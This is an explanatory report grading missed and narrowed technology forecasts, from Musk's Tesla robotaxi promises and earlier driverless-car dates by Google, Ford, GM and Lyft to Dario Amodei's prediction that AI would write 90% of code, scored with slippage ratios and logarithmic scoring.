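The prediction Musk came closest to meeting was also his narrowest. On the January 2025 earnings call, he said that Tesla would launch "unsupervised Full Self-Driving as a paid service in Austin in June". Fortune (2025) reported that he expected other American cities to follow soon after. In June he gave the launch date as "Tentatively June 22" and warned that it could shift because Tesla was being "super paranoid about safety" (Hetzner, 2025, *Tesla bulls have been waiting years for this day*).

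Tesla opened the service to paying passengers in Austin on 22 June. But each car had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, who could press a button to make an emergency stop. Only invited passengers could ride, at set times and within a set area.

The fairest assessment is that Tesla launched a paid service on time and an unsupervised one late. The empty driver's seat was misleading, because the person responsible for stepping in had only moved to the passenger seat. TeslaMagz's *Tesla Q3, 2025 earnings call* (2025), a summary of the October 2025 call, describes the Austin fleet as having driven more than a quarter of a million miles "without drivers", but a monitor was in the car for those miles.

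Musk kept another date that month in full. He had said that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home for the first time on 28 June, and a Model Y drove about fifteen miles to an apartment complex near Austin. Musk said nobody was on board or controlling it remotely. Tesla then put the standard supervised software back on the car, so its new owner could not repeat the trip.

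In September 2025 Musk wrote that there "should be no safety driver by end of year". Tesla's first few cars missed that deadline by about three weeks. Tesla began rides without a monitor in Austin in January 2026, and its safety report counts its driverless record from 22 January, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). On 20 August, Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors. Counting from the January 2025 call, the ratio is 2.4 for the first unsupervised rides and about 3.7 for the full fleet.

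### Half the population by the end of 2025

On Tesla's earnings call of 23 July 2025, a month after the Austin launch, Musk said the company's driverless taxis would probably be available to half of all Americans by the end of the year. He called this a goal and said it depended on regulatory approval.

By October the plan was smaller. TeslaMagz reports that it was to operate in eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of the year, with Nevada, Florida and Arizona as likely locations, and to remove safety drivers from large parts of Austin. At the end of December, Tesla was operating in two areas, Austin with monitors and the San Francisco Bay Area with a human in the driver's seat. Even counting every resident of both areas, the services covered around 3% of Americans, and neither was autonomous in the sense Musk had meant.

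Musk made only slightly less ambitious predictions for 2026. In January he forecast that by the end of the year fully autonomous Teslas would cover a quarter to half of the country and operate in dozens of major cities. With less than four weeks left, they operate in eight. He had also predicted in April 2025 that there would be "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" in the second half of 2026. For that to come true, the fleet would have to grow about a thousandfold by 31 December.

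Tesla's own plan for the year was more realistic. In January 2026 the company said it would add seven cities in the first half of the year. It opened two by the end of June and the seventh on 9 November, so the expansion took about 1.9 times as long as planned.

### The service in December 2026

| Area | First rides without anyone supervising in the car | Service area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
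| Austin | January 2026 | 690 |
| Dallas | 18 April 2026 | 150 |
| Houston | 18 April 2026 | 254 |
| Miami | 3 July 2026 | 59 |
| Orlando | 21 July 2026 | 26 |
| Tampa Bay | 21 July 2026 | 24 |
| Fort Worth | 2 November 2026 | 144 |
| San Antonio | 9 November 2026 | 274 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | None; a safety driver is in every car | 1,096 |

The eight unsupervised zones total about 1,600 square miles, less than the area of Delaware. In *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, Lambert (2026) writes that California is the exception because the state requires a safety driver unless a company reports data to its motor vehicle department, and Tesla doesn't want to release the data. He adds that the service mostly stayed on slow roads and avoided highways inside its zones.

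The fleet is small but growing fast. The Texas register had 811 Teslas authorised for driverless use on 21 October and 1,958 six weeks later, in December. Of those 1,958, 1,224 are Cybercabs, two-seat cars without a steering wheel or pedals, which Tesla began using for paid rides in Austin in September. Musk had said in October 2024 that the Cybercab would go into production in 2026, and it did, although production began very slowly. The register does not show how many of the authorised cars are in service. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* that Tesla had only 34 cars to cover its newly redrawn Houston zone in late October.

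At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Tesla said that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) notes that this figure is unaudited. In October, reports of the unsupervised total had ranged from nearly 2 million to 3.3 million miles. For the unsupervised total to reach 10 million by the meeting, each registered car would have had to average more than 100 miles a day, starting almost as soon as Tesla registered it, which is possible for a taxi. But in a comment published by CleanTechnica, a reader had warned that Tesla tends to combine driverless miles with miles from the Bay Area, where people sit at the wheel. The December total would be easier to judge if Tesla reported the two separately.

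The evidence on safety is still thin. Electrek estimated in January 2026 that the fleet had crashed about once every 55,000 miles, mostly with monitors on board, compared with about once every 200,000 miles for human drivers, including crashes nobody reports to the police. For the driverless period from 22 January to 18 October, Tesla reports no injuries and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. That is encouraging, but American drivers injure somebody only about once every two million miles, so two or three million miles without an injury could be luck.

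### From any road to Tesla's zones

In 2015 Musk described a car that would drive itself on any road in any conditions. The car he described in 2019 still had no geofence, and it would earn its owner money. Tesla now plans to offer owners something much more limited. On the earnings call of 21 October 2026, one of the most popular shareholder questions was when unsupervised FSD would reach customers' cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said it would be the second quarter of 2027. Dow (2026) remarks in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that "middle of next year" had replaced the usual "end of next year".

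The more important change was to what owners would get. Elluswamy described owners adding their cars to the robotaxi fleet that Tesla manages. Lambert explains that an owner's car would then drive unsupervised only where the robotaxis already run, which at the time meant six metropolitan areas outside California. *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that Model Ys are to go first, with a new version of the software, and that Tesla has not said what owners will earn or who will insure the cars. This is a fairly clear case of scope narrowing, since someone who paid for a car that would drive them to work while they slept may get one that can carry robotaxi passengers in part of Dallas.

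The smaller promise is also late. In July 2025 Musk said "confidently" that owners would be able to add their cars to the fleet during 2026. If Tesla does it by the end of June 2027, the actual wait will be about 1.3 times the predicted one, which would be one of his best ratios. At the December shareholder meeting he described such a network again, comparing it to Uber and Airbnb, but according to Modern Robotics he gave no start date.

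The first privately owned cars to drive unsupervised may be Cybercabs. Tesla is trying to deliver some before the end of 2026, though Musk expects the company to keep the great majority, as Hogan reports in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*. The cars it sells will run only inside geofences, and Tesla's terms limit them to private use, so owners may not run them as taxis. In December Musk said that Tesla had not finished the software an owner needs to rescue a stuck car, and that he was hurrying the first sales partly to win a bet (Landymore, 2026, *Elon Musk Is Rushing a Tesla Business Move*). Tesla may make businesses a better offer. In September it began looking for fleet buyers while the FSD owners it had promised an income were still waiting for it, as Dow (2026) complained in *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales*.

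Tesla's plans for customers have shrunk, but Musk's own forecasts are again as ambitious as they were in 2015. At the same December meeting, he said he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Ehsan describes this as a personal forecast, separate from the company's guidance to investors (*Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, 2026). Minutes later, Musk said Tesla had to be "careful about the expansion".

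The claim is hard to grade, even with a probability attached, because "work" can mean two things. If it means that the software could drive competently in any country, nobody can check it where driverless cars are illegal. If it means that customers will be able to use the software, nearly every government would have to approve it within thirteen months, and so far nine European Union countries have approved the supervised version. The 99% figure is hard to defend on either reading. A year earlier, according to *5 big takeaways from Tesla's Q3 earnings call*, Musk was "100% confident" that Tesla could solve unsupervised driving at far better than human safety, but he gave no date.

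There is a serious argument for Musk's optimism. Other robotaxi companies use lidar, which measures distances with lasers, while Tesla relies on cameras and a single AI system trained on driving from everywhere. If that system can drive safely in one city, it should need little extra work in the next, and Tesla could extend the service to a very large number of cars with a software update. Hetzner considered this the real significance of the Austin launch. The seven cities Tesla added between April and November 2026 are some evidence for the argument. The small zones and slow roads are evidence against it, as is a claim by the reader quoted in CleanTechnica that Tesla had staff label Austin's important road features for months beforehand. If each new city needs that kind of preparation, expanding to "everywhere on Earth" would take much more than a software update.

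### Late, but delivered?

Musk doesn't deny that he is usually late. According to Reuters' *Factbox-Elon Musk's late and unfulfilled Tesla promises* (2025), he has described himself as pathologically optimistic and says that he does deliver in the end, "which is the important thing". This defence is worth testing properly, because a company that delivers something valuable in six years instead of two may still have done better than one that attempted less and finished on time.

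Tesla has delivered some products late and scrapped or postponed others. Musk showed the Cybertruck, an electric pickup, in 2019 and planned to start production in late 2021. Production started in 2023, after roughly twice the promised time. Tesla scrapped the $25,000 car he announced in 2020, according to Reuters. Reuters also listed a new Roadster sports car, due in 2020, as delayed to 2025.

Tesla has delivered a robotaxi service and has run a car without a supervisor, which some people said it would never do. But the service is not the car Musk promised, one that takes its owner anywhere without supervision. That car is now nine years past the date he gave in December 2015. He met his dates for the Austin opening, which came with monitors, the delivery from the factory, and the start of Cybercab production in April 2026, which he had announced that January. All three were due within months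 and involved things Tesla was already building or testing. He has never met a date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars. Hudson Labs (2026) has graded 151 of his public predictions about Tesla since 2019, on all subjects, including those that came true.

Lateness also matters more for a car than for a rocket, because the customer has already paid and the car is wearing out. In October 2016 Tesla said that every car it was building had the hardware needed for full self-driving. Hetzner recalls that Tesla launched FSD that year with a staged video, which it has since taken down, and said that it only needed to validate the software. Tesla has since replaced the driving computer twice in new cars. It presented one replacement at Autonomy Day in 2019, but on the January 2025 earnings call Musk conceded that this computer was also inadequate and that Tesla would have to upgrade it for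 owners who had bought FSD.

In October 2025 Musk told investors that new software would be enough to make millions of Teslas already on the road drive themselves, according to CapEdge's *Tesla, Inc. Q3 2025 Earnings Transcript* (2025). He may be right about the current generation. He said the robotaxis that opened the Austin service were "unmodified Tesla cars coming straight from the factory", and similar Model Ys now carry passengers without supervision. But Tesla told buyers much the same in 2016, and they have waited ten years. The first customer-owned cars that Tesla plans to admit to its robotaxi fleet, in 2027, are Model Ys, which it did not yet sell in 2016.

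## Google, Ford, GM and Lyft: driverless cars promised for 2017 to 2021

Like Elon Musk, Google, Ford, General Motors (GM) and the ride-hailing company Lyft named years by which cars would carry people with nobody at the wheel. They made these predictions between 2012 and 2018, and most of the years they named fell between 2017 and 2021. Google's project, now called Waymo, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). Ford and GM gave up after spending billions of dollars, and Lyft sold its self-driving division five months before its first predicted date.

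| Speaker and date | Claim | Due | What existed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, Sept 2012 | "Ordinary people" can experience a self-driving car within about five years | Sept 2017 | Free trial rides for selected Phoenix families, with a test driver |
| Chris Urmson, Google, Mar 2015 | His elder son will not get a driving licence | Sept 2019 | A small paid service near Phoenix, mostly with test drivers |
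| Ford, Aug 2016 | A high-volume robotaxi without steering wheel or pedals | End of 2021 | A few test cars in Miami, with safety drivers |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, Sept 2016 | Most Lyft rides will be autonomous | Sept 2021 | A few test cars, with safety drivers |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, Sept 2016 | Private car ownership will all but end in large American cities | 2025 | Almost no change in car ownership |
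| GM, Nov 2017 | A commercial driverless service at scale in dense cities | End of 2019 | Test cars in San Francisco |
| Waymo, Mar 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | Several hundred cars |

### Brin's five years

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, predicted when driverless cars would arrive on 25 September 2012, when California's governor came to the company's headquarters to sign a law on testing them. Accounts of his prediction differ. Computerworld quoted him as saying that one could count on one hand the years until "ordinary people can experience this". Consumer Watchdog's *Jerry Brown Signs Driverless Car Bill* reports that the technology might take a handful of years to become widely available. MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012) reports that he expected autonomous cars to be commercially available within a decade.

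On 8 October 2020, Waymo began letting anyone in about 50 square miles of suburban Phoenix order a car with no one in the driver's seat. Reports disagree on how late this was.

| What Brin predicted | Due | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people can experience it | Sept 2017 | 1.6 |
| It is widely available | Sept 2017 | At least 2.8, unless 14 cities count as "widely" |
| It is commercially available, as a paid ride | Sept 2022 | 0.8 |
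| It is commercially available, as a car for sale | Sept 2022 | At least 1.4 |

The same service therefore arrived either three years after Brin's date or two years before it, depending on which version of his prediction is used. The Computerworld version is the best one to use because it quotes the whole prediction, and its score of 1.6 is good for a driverless-car prediction of that period. "Experience" is a loose word, though, and could cover the free rides that Waymo began giving Phoenix families in April 2017, inside the five years, with a test driver at the wheel. Those rides shouldn't count, because Brin said the same day that the cars would help people who are blind or drunk, and they gain little from a car that needs a sighted, sober driver.

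### Urmson's son

Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, was more careful about his date than people remember. In *How a driverless car sees the road*, a TED talk of March 2015, he said it was "hard to say" when the cars would be ready because the problem was so complicated. Moments later he said that his elder son was 11 and could get a licence in four and a half years. "My team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen," he said.

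This caution was missing from later accounts. In October, when his son was 12, Urmson told journalists that his goal was for the boy not to need a licence. Levin (2015), in *Google's self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think*, took this as a "four-year time horizon" for a car that people could buy.

Urmson revised the date within a year. In March 2016, he said at a festival in Austin that the wait might be three years or thirty, depending on where people lived, according to The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016). He left Google that August and later co-founded the self-driving company Aurora. In spring 2018, according to TribLive, he called the thought of his son soon getting a learner's permit "absolutely terrifying". In July 2025, Waymo began letting 14- to 17-year-olds in Phoenix ride alone, which is the nearest thing to what Urmson had wanted for his son. For a teenager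 who lived there, the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted one would be 2.3.

His next forecast was much better. In 2019 he told Slate that he expected small-scale deployment of a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, and that the cars would take 30 to 50 years to be everywhere (Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*). Five years later Waymo had about 700 cars in three metropolitan areas. This forecast is also far easier to grade than the one about his son because it gives a number of cars.

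### Waymo's 20,000 Jaguars

Alphabet, Google's parent company, made the project a separate business called Waymo in 2016. In March 2018 Waymo announced a deal with Jaguar Land Rover, which wrote in its press release that Waymo would launch a self-driving service for the public later that year (Jaguar Land Rover, 2018). Waymo opened one in Phoenix on 5 December 2018, but with test drivers at the wheel and only for people who had already taken part in its trials. The service became driverless and open to everyone in October 2020, which gives a ratio of 3.3 between the actual and predicted waits.

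Waymo's fleet forecast became more definite with each repetition. *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (Waymo, 2018) promised "up to 20,000" electric Jaguar I-PACEs "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips in a typical day. Jaguar Land Rover gave the period as the first two years of production and described "a potential one million trips per day". The Columbian said the cars would arrive between 2020 and 2022 and "will provide" up to a million rides. Route Fifty (2018) said the fleet would be capable of a million trips a day in 2020, the year the first deliveries were due.

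Any number below 20,000 satisfies "up to 20,000", so the forecast can't be proved false, but a city that planned its streets around that figure would have been badly misled. In *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, Herger (2026) cites a Bloomberg breakdown of Waymo's fleet that adds up to a little over 3,600 cars in September 2026. That is less than a fifth of 20,000, nearly four years after the deliveries were due to end, and it includes cars that are not Jaguars. Jaguar has since stopped making the I-PACE, so the forecast will never come true in its original form.

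The number of trips is even further behind. The old target of a million trips a day from 20,000 cars would be 50 per car. Waymo's half a million trips a week is about 70,000 a day, or roughly 20 per car. Its more recent target, a million trips a *week* by the end of 2026, is a seventh of the old one, and in November Waymo had said only that it was more than halfway there.

### Waymo in late 2026

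Waymo took five years to expand from one metropolitan area to five, then opened nine more in the first nine months of 2026. Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened in September, bringing the total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Washington, which Waymo had announced for 2026, was not among the 14. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles to its existing zones (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

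California's regulator publishes unusually detailed figures on Waymo's service. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million rides in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But over the quarter, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Waymo may have added cars faster than it found riders, or it may have been preparing new areas, but it's impossible to tell which from the data.

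Waymo's safety evidence is much stronger than Tesla's. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. According to Waymo, they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. In the company's safety data, the 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58.

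Waymo made that comparison itself. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had mostly similar results, though it covers only about 50 million miles, from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, as Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports. The exception was Austin, where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo did not open to the public there until 2025, so the Austin figure is probably based on little driving.

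### Ford and Argo AI

In October 2015, Levin wrote, most car executives thought a commercial autonomous car was a decade or more away, but Google's progress had "lit a fire" under them. Ten months later Ford promised a robotaxi for 2021.

Ford made the promise under Mark Fields, and his successor as chief executive, Jim Hackett, took part of it back. "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles," Hackett told the Detroit Economic Club in April 2019. He kept 2021 as the date for the first car but said its uses would be narrow and geofenced because the problem was so complex. Ford had already mentioned a geofence on its website in 2016, so the main change was that Hackett no longer promised high volume.

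In April 2020 Ford moved the launch to 2022, citing the pandemic's possible effect on customer behavior. By the end of 2021, Ford and Argo AI, which was writing the driving software, were offering rides to Lyft customers in Miami. The cars were Ford Escapes with a steering wheel, pedals and a safety driver. In May 2022 Argo began running cars with nobody at the wheel in Miami and Austin, but only for its own employees. That October Ford and Volkswagen, the other main investor, closed Argo, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion.

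Ford admitted more openly than most companies that its prediction had been too optimistic, and did so before the date arrived. It probably helped that Hackett was correcting a predecessor's promise.

### GM and Cruise

GM got further. It had bought the San Francisco start-up Cruise in 2016, and on 30 November 2017 it told investors it planned to launch a large-scale commercial driverless service in dense cities in 2019. The Robot Report described hundreds of Chevrolet Bolts being tested for this in San Francisco and Arizona. In January 2018 GM asked the federal government for permission to put a version of the Bolt without a steering wheel or pedals on the road in 2019, two years ahead of Ford's target.

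In July 2019 Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, announced that the service would not open that year. He wrote that Cruise needed many more test miles to show that the cars were safe, and he did not name a new date. In June 2022 Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco, with about 30 cars running at night in part of the city. That gives a ratio of 2.2, although this service was much smaller than one "at scale". Cruise then expanded quickly, and Brooks credits it with the first regular driverless service in the downtown of a major city.

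On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The DMV called the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not initially showing officials the video of the dragging. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

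GM stopped funding the robotaxi business on 10 December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. According to Wladawsky-Berger, it folded Cruise into the units that develop driver assistance for private cars. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. It did not say that driverless taxis were impossible, and Waymo was already giving about 150,000 paid rides a week. Smaller companies were leaving too. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies had a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58.

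GM and Ford have both since set a more modest goal for 2028, a privately owned car that lets its driver look away from the road on some highways.

### Lyft's majority

Of the four companies, Lyft made the broadest predictions and had little control over whether they came true. Its co-founder and president, John Zimmer, wrote in *The Third Transportation Revolution* (18 September 2016) that autonomous fleets "will account for the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" and that by 2025 private car ownership "will all-but end in major U.S. cities".

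By September 2021, autonomous cars provided far less than 1% of Lyft's rides, and those cars had safety drivers. Lyft had sold its self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary in April for $550 million.

Lyft had also moved the date two years earlier. In the prospectus for its public share sale in March 2019, it said its goal was to have an autonomous network capable of providing most of its rides within ten years. That pushed the target from 2021 to 2029 and replaced the prediction that autonomous vehicles "will account for" most rides with a goal of being able to provide them. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so it is probably a better record of what Lyft believed than Zimmer's essay.

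In October 2022 Zimmer said at a conference that he could not imagine Lyft operating without drivers within the next decade or more. That is hard to reconcile with the essay, but he doesn't seem to have withdrawn either of its dates. He stepped down as president in 2023.

The claim about car ownership failed completely. About nine in ten American households still have a car, and New York is the only large city where most do not. Even if robotaxis had arrived on time, people would also have had to find them cheap and dependable enough to sell their cars. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, now makes a similar prediction with a later date. He says that nobody will need a driving licence in 15 to 20 years (Fore, 2026, *The end of the driver's license*).

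Hackett was the only one of these executives to say plainly that the forecast had been wrong. Ammann announced the delay but presented it as time for further testing. Brin seems to have let his date pass without comment.

### Why the cars took longer

In his TED talk, Urmson gave a calculation that helps explain the missed dates. American drivers make a mistake that leads to an accident about once every 100,000 miles. A self-driving system makes about ten decisions a second, which is roughly a thousand per mile, or 100 million over the same distance. If one decision in a million caused a crash, the car would crash a hundred times as often as a person.

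Most of the remaining mistakes happen in situations that are each rare. Urmson's example was a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles on a road in Mountain View. The car had never encountered anything like it, but it slowed down and got past safely. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *When Will the Driverless Car Arrive?*, he said in a later talk that the difficulty of understanding what human drivers expect was "the heart of the problem".

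Some of the situations are not very strange. In 2015 Urmson showed a Google car steering around construction cones and described how it recognised a police car by its flashing lights. On 11 November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into an active construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Nusca writes that similar incidents had already halted freeway rides in May and continued despite Waymo's corrections. The company has now suspended freeway rides in every city. It has also issued recalls over flooded roads, gates, chains and stopped school buses, according to *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* in Roads & Bridges.

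A company also has to prove that its car is safe, which can cost more time than making it safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a fleet would have to drive. At American drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of seeing no deaths in *n* miles is

e^(−1.09 × n ÷ 100,000,000)

which falls to 5% when *n* reaches about 275 million. A fleet would need to drive that far without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years.

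No company can do this before it opens to passengers. Waymo's total reached 270 million miles only in 2026, after years of paid service. Companies have to argue that their cars are safe from simulations, test drives and less serious crashes. California's new rules require 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, another 50,000 without one, and "a structured safety case" (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). That mileage is a tiny fraction of RAND's figure, so most of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

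Remote assistance let companies remove the driver before the software could handle everything. Wladawsky-Berger, citing reporting in the *New York Times*, recalls that companies avoided talking about it for years. In November 2023 the newspaper reported that Cruise's staff had been stepping in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote help 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or once every 206 miles. The figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap is large enough that Waymo's cars very probably need less help than Cruise's did.

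Remote help can also fail when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm the decision. So many cars sent requests that the replies were delayed, and stationary robotaxis blocked intersections. The cars sometimes need help in person too. Brooks describes an app through which Waymo pays people about $20 to shut a door that a passenger has left open.

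Finally, companies have had to open city by city. In Dallas, people on a waiting list could ride with Waymo from February and everyone else from August, with driverless freeway testing still to come (*From the road*, Waymo, 2026). Weather makes this harder. Google's cars located themselves by matching sensor readings to a detailed map, and snow can hide much of what is on the map. "The map we use doesn't work when the world changes," Urmson said in 2016 (Gizmodo). He expected the cars to come first to places with good weather and easy roads (Fox Business, *Everything We Learned About Google's Self-Driving Car at SXSW*), and Waymo started in the suburbs of Phoenix. Of Waymo's 14 cities, Denver is the first with regularly snowy winters, and the service there opened only in September.

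## Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code within six months

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months. Predictions about AI systems that write software can have much shorter deadlines than predictions about robotaxis. Customers can start using such a system on the day its maker releases it, while a robotaxi company has to collect test miles, permits and maps before it can open in a new city.

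Amodei made the prediction while answering a question about jobs in a public interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. On when AI would be writing "90 percent of the code", he said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that within a year "we may be" at the point where AI wrote "essentially all" of it.

The first sentence is a forecast, due by 10 September 2025 at the latest, while the second says only what "may" happen and so can't be wrong. Amodei gave no odds for either, although a few minutes earlier he had put "70 or 80 percent" on a longer forecast about AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners. He also listed what programmers would still have to do, such as deciding what an app is for, designing it and judging whether the design is secure. He expected AI to take over those tasks eventually, but he did not predict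 that programmers would be out of work by September.

The forecast was bold even for his own company. Anthropic had released Claude Code, a tool that lets its AI model Claude write and run code by itself, only two weeks earlier. Before that release, Claude's share of the company's finished code was "in the low single digits", according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published a year later.

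### What Amodei said when the six months were up

In September 2025 Amodei said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". He complained that people thought his prediction had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". Some critics may have reasoned that way, but ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* and a column in The Information pointed out that AI was writing far less than 90% of the code.

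In October Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, interviewed Amodei. Amodei brought up the prediction himself and said that "within Anthropic and within a number of companies that we work with" it was "absolutely true". Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. "On many teams," Amodei replied, "not uniformly." MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's headline, "Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code", omitted this qualification.

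Amodei narrowed the scope of his prediction twice. In March, he said "the code" without specifying whose. In October, he applied the prediction to Anthropic and some of its customers, and one question later to many of Anthropic's teams.

### Whose code, and which code

If "the code" means all software being written, which is the most natural reading, the prediction failed badly. In April 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated over 30% of the company's code. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put his company's share at 20% to 30%, as Fortune (2025) reported. In September The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F and estimated, from industry surveys, that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code in finished products. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but all of these figures are far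 below 90%.

A more charitable grader would look only at Anthropic and then have to decide which code to count. Programmers "merge" code when they add it to the shared codebase that colleagues build on or customers use. They also write scripts they run once and throw away, which AI makes very easy to produce.

In October 2025, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, in which its researcher Ryan Greenblatt concluded that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged. The share was about 90% on a minority of teams. He thought the overall share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if throwaway scripts were included, but that this was hard to measure.

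| Reading | Position around September 2025 | Grade at six months | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | Roughly 20% to 40% | False | A steep rise in 2026, but no good measurement |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About half | False | Over 80% in May 2026, over 90% in September 2026 |
| Any useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Perhaps close to 90% | Possibly true | Anthropic's leaders estimate 90% or more |
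| Code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% | True, but far narrower than the prediction | None needed |

Greenblatt had no access to Anthropic's records, so he relied on public statements and private conversations with employees, one of whom had claimed at a conference that the company was already at 90%. His estimate looks reasonable given Anthropic's later figures. A straight line from about 3% in February 2025 to 80% in May 2026 would pass through 44% in October 2025. The real share was probably somewhat higher, since a spokesperson gave a range of 70% to 90% in January 2026, but reaching 90% by autumn 2025 would have required a much steeper rise.

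Anthropic has also more or less confirmed why the two sides disagreed. In a footnote to its June 2026 essay, it explained that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code. The footnote does not mention Amodei's prediction, but it is the closest Anthropic has come to publishing a correction.

### Greenblatt's complaint

Greenblatt thought the fair reading of the prediction was that AI would write 90% of the code merged at Anthropic, and that this would take nine to fifteen months instead of three to six. A miss of that size is small compared with those in predictions about self-driving cars. He was more bothered that Amodei had called the prediction "absolutely true" when it was probably false, and had then qualified the statement without clearly withdrawing it. He blamed Amodei rather than the journalists for the misleading headlines.

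Amodei had an interest in the prediction coming true, since that would have made him look like a good forecaster and Anthropic's products look stronger. Greenblatt worried about what would follow, because Anthropic also asks the public to trust its warnings about dangerous AI and still had a much larger forecast pending, that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027.

Greenblatt also wrote that people often misquote Amodei, especially by turning "we may be" into a firm promise that AI would write everything within a year. Someone who listened to the whole exchange with Benioff could have gotten roughly the right idea. Greenblatt praised Amodei for making a prediction that anyone could check, and worried that criticism like his own might discourage executives from making more.

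### Scoring the miss

When forecasters state probabilities, the logarithmic score gives a definite measure of how much one miss should lower a listener's trust in them. Each forecaster's score, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0. Everyone else scores below zero, down to minus infinity for a forecaster who gave the actual outcome no chance. The rule is popular because forecasters can expect their best score by stating the odds they really believe.

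Since Amodei gave no probability, Greenblatt inferred one. "Three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half months, and he took this to imply about a 65% chance of success within six. Suppose a doubter had given 15%. (That number is assumed for the example, because Greenblatt did not publish odds beforehand.) The prediction failed, so what counts is the probability each gave to failure:

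- Amodei gave failure 35%, and log₂(0.35) is about −1.5.
- The doubter gave failure 85%, and log₂(0.85) is about −0.2.

The doubter wins by log₂(0.85 ÷ 0.35), or about 1.3 bits. Greenblatt himself guessed that he would have won "a little over 1 bit". If AI had reached 90% in time, Amodei would have won by log₂(0.65 ÷ 0.15), or about 2.1 bits. That margin is larger because the doubter's forecast would have been further from the outcome than Amodei's was.

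Each bit doubles the odds in favour of one forecaster over the other. After a gap of 1.3 bits, a listener who had trusted the two equally should give the doubter about 71% of the trust and Amodei 29%. That shift is noticeable, but too small to justify dismissing Amodei.

The result depends little on the 15% assumed for the doubter. At 30% the doubter would have won by 1 bit, and a doubter certain of failure would have won by only 1.5. The result depends far more on how sure Amodei was. Greenblatt reads "I think we'll be there in three to six months" as 65%, which is generous because the sentence contains no "probably". It could easily mean 90%, and then the 15% doubter would have won by 3.1 bits, an eightfold change in the odds.

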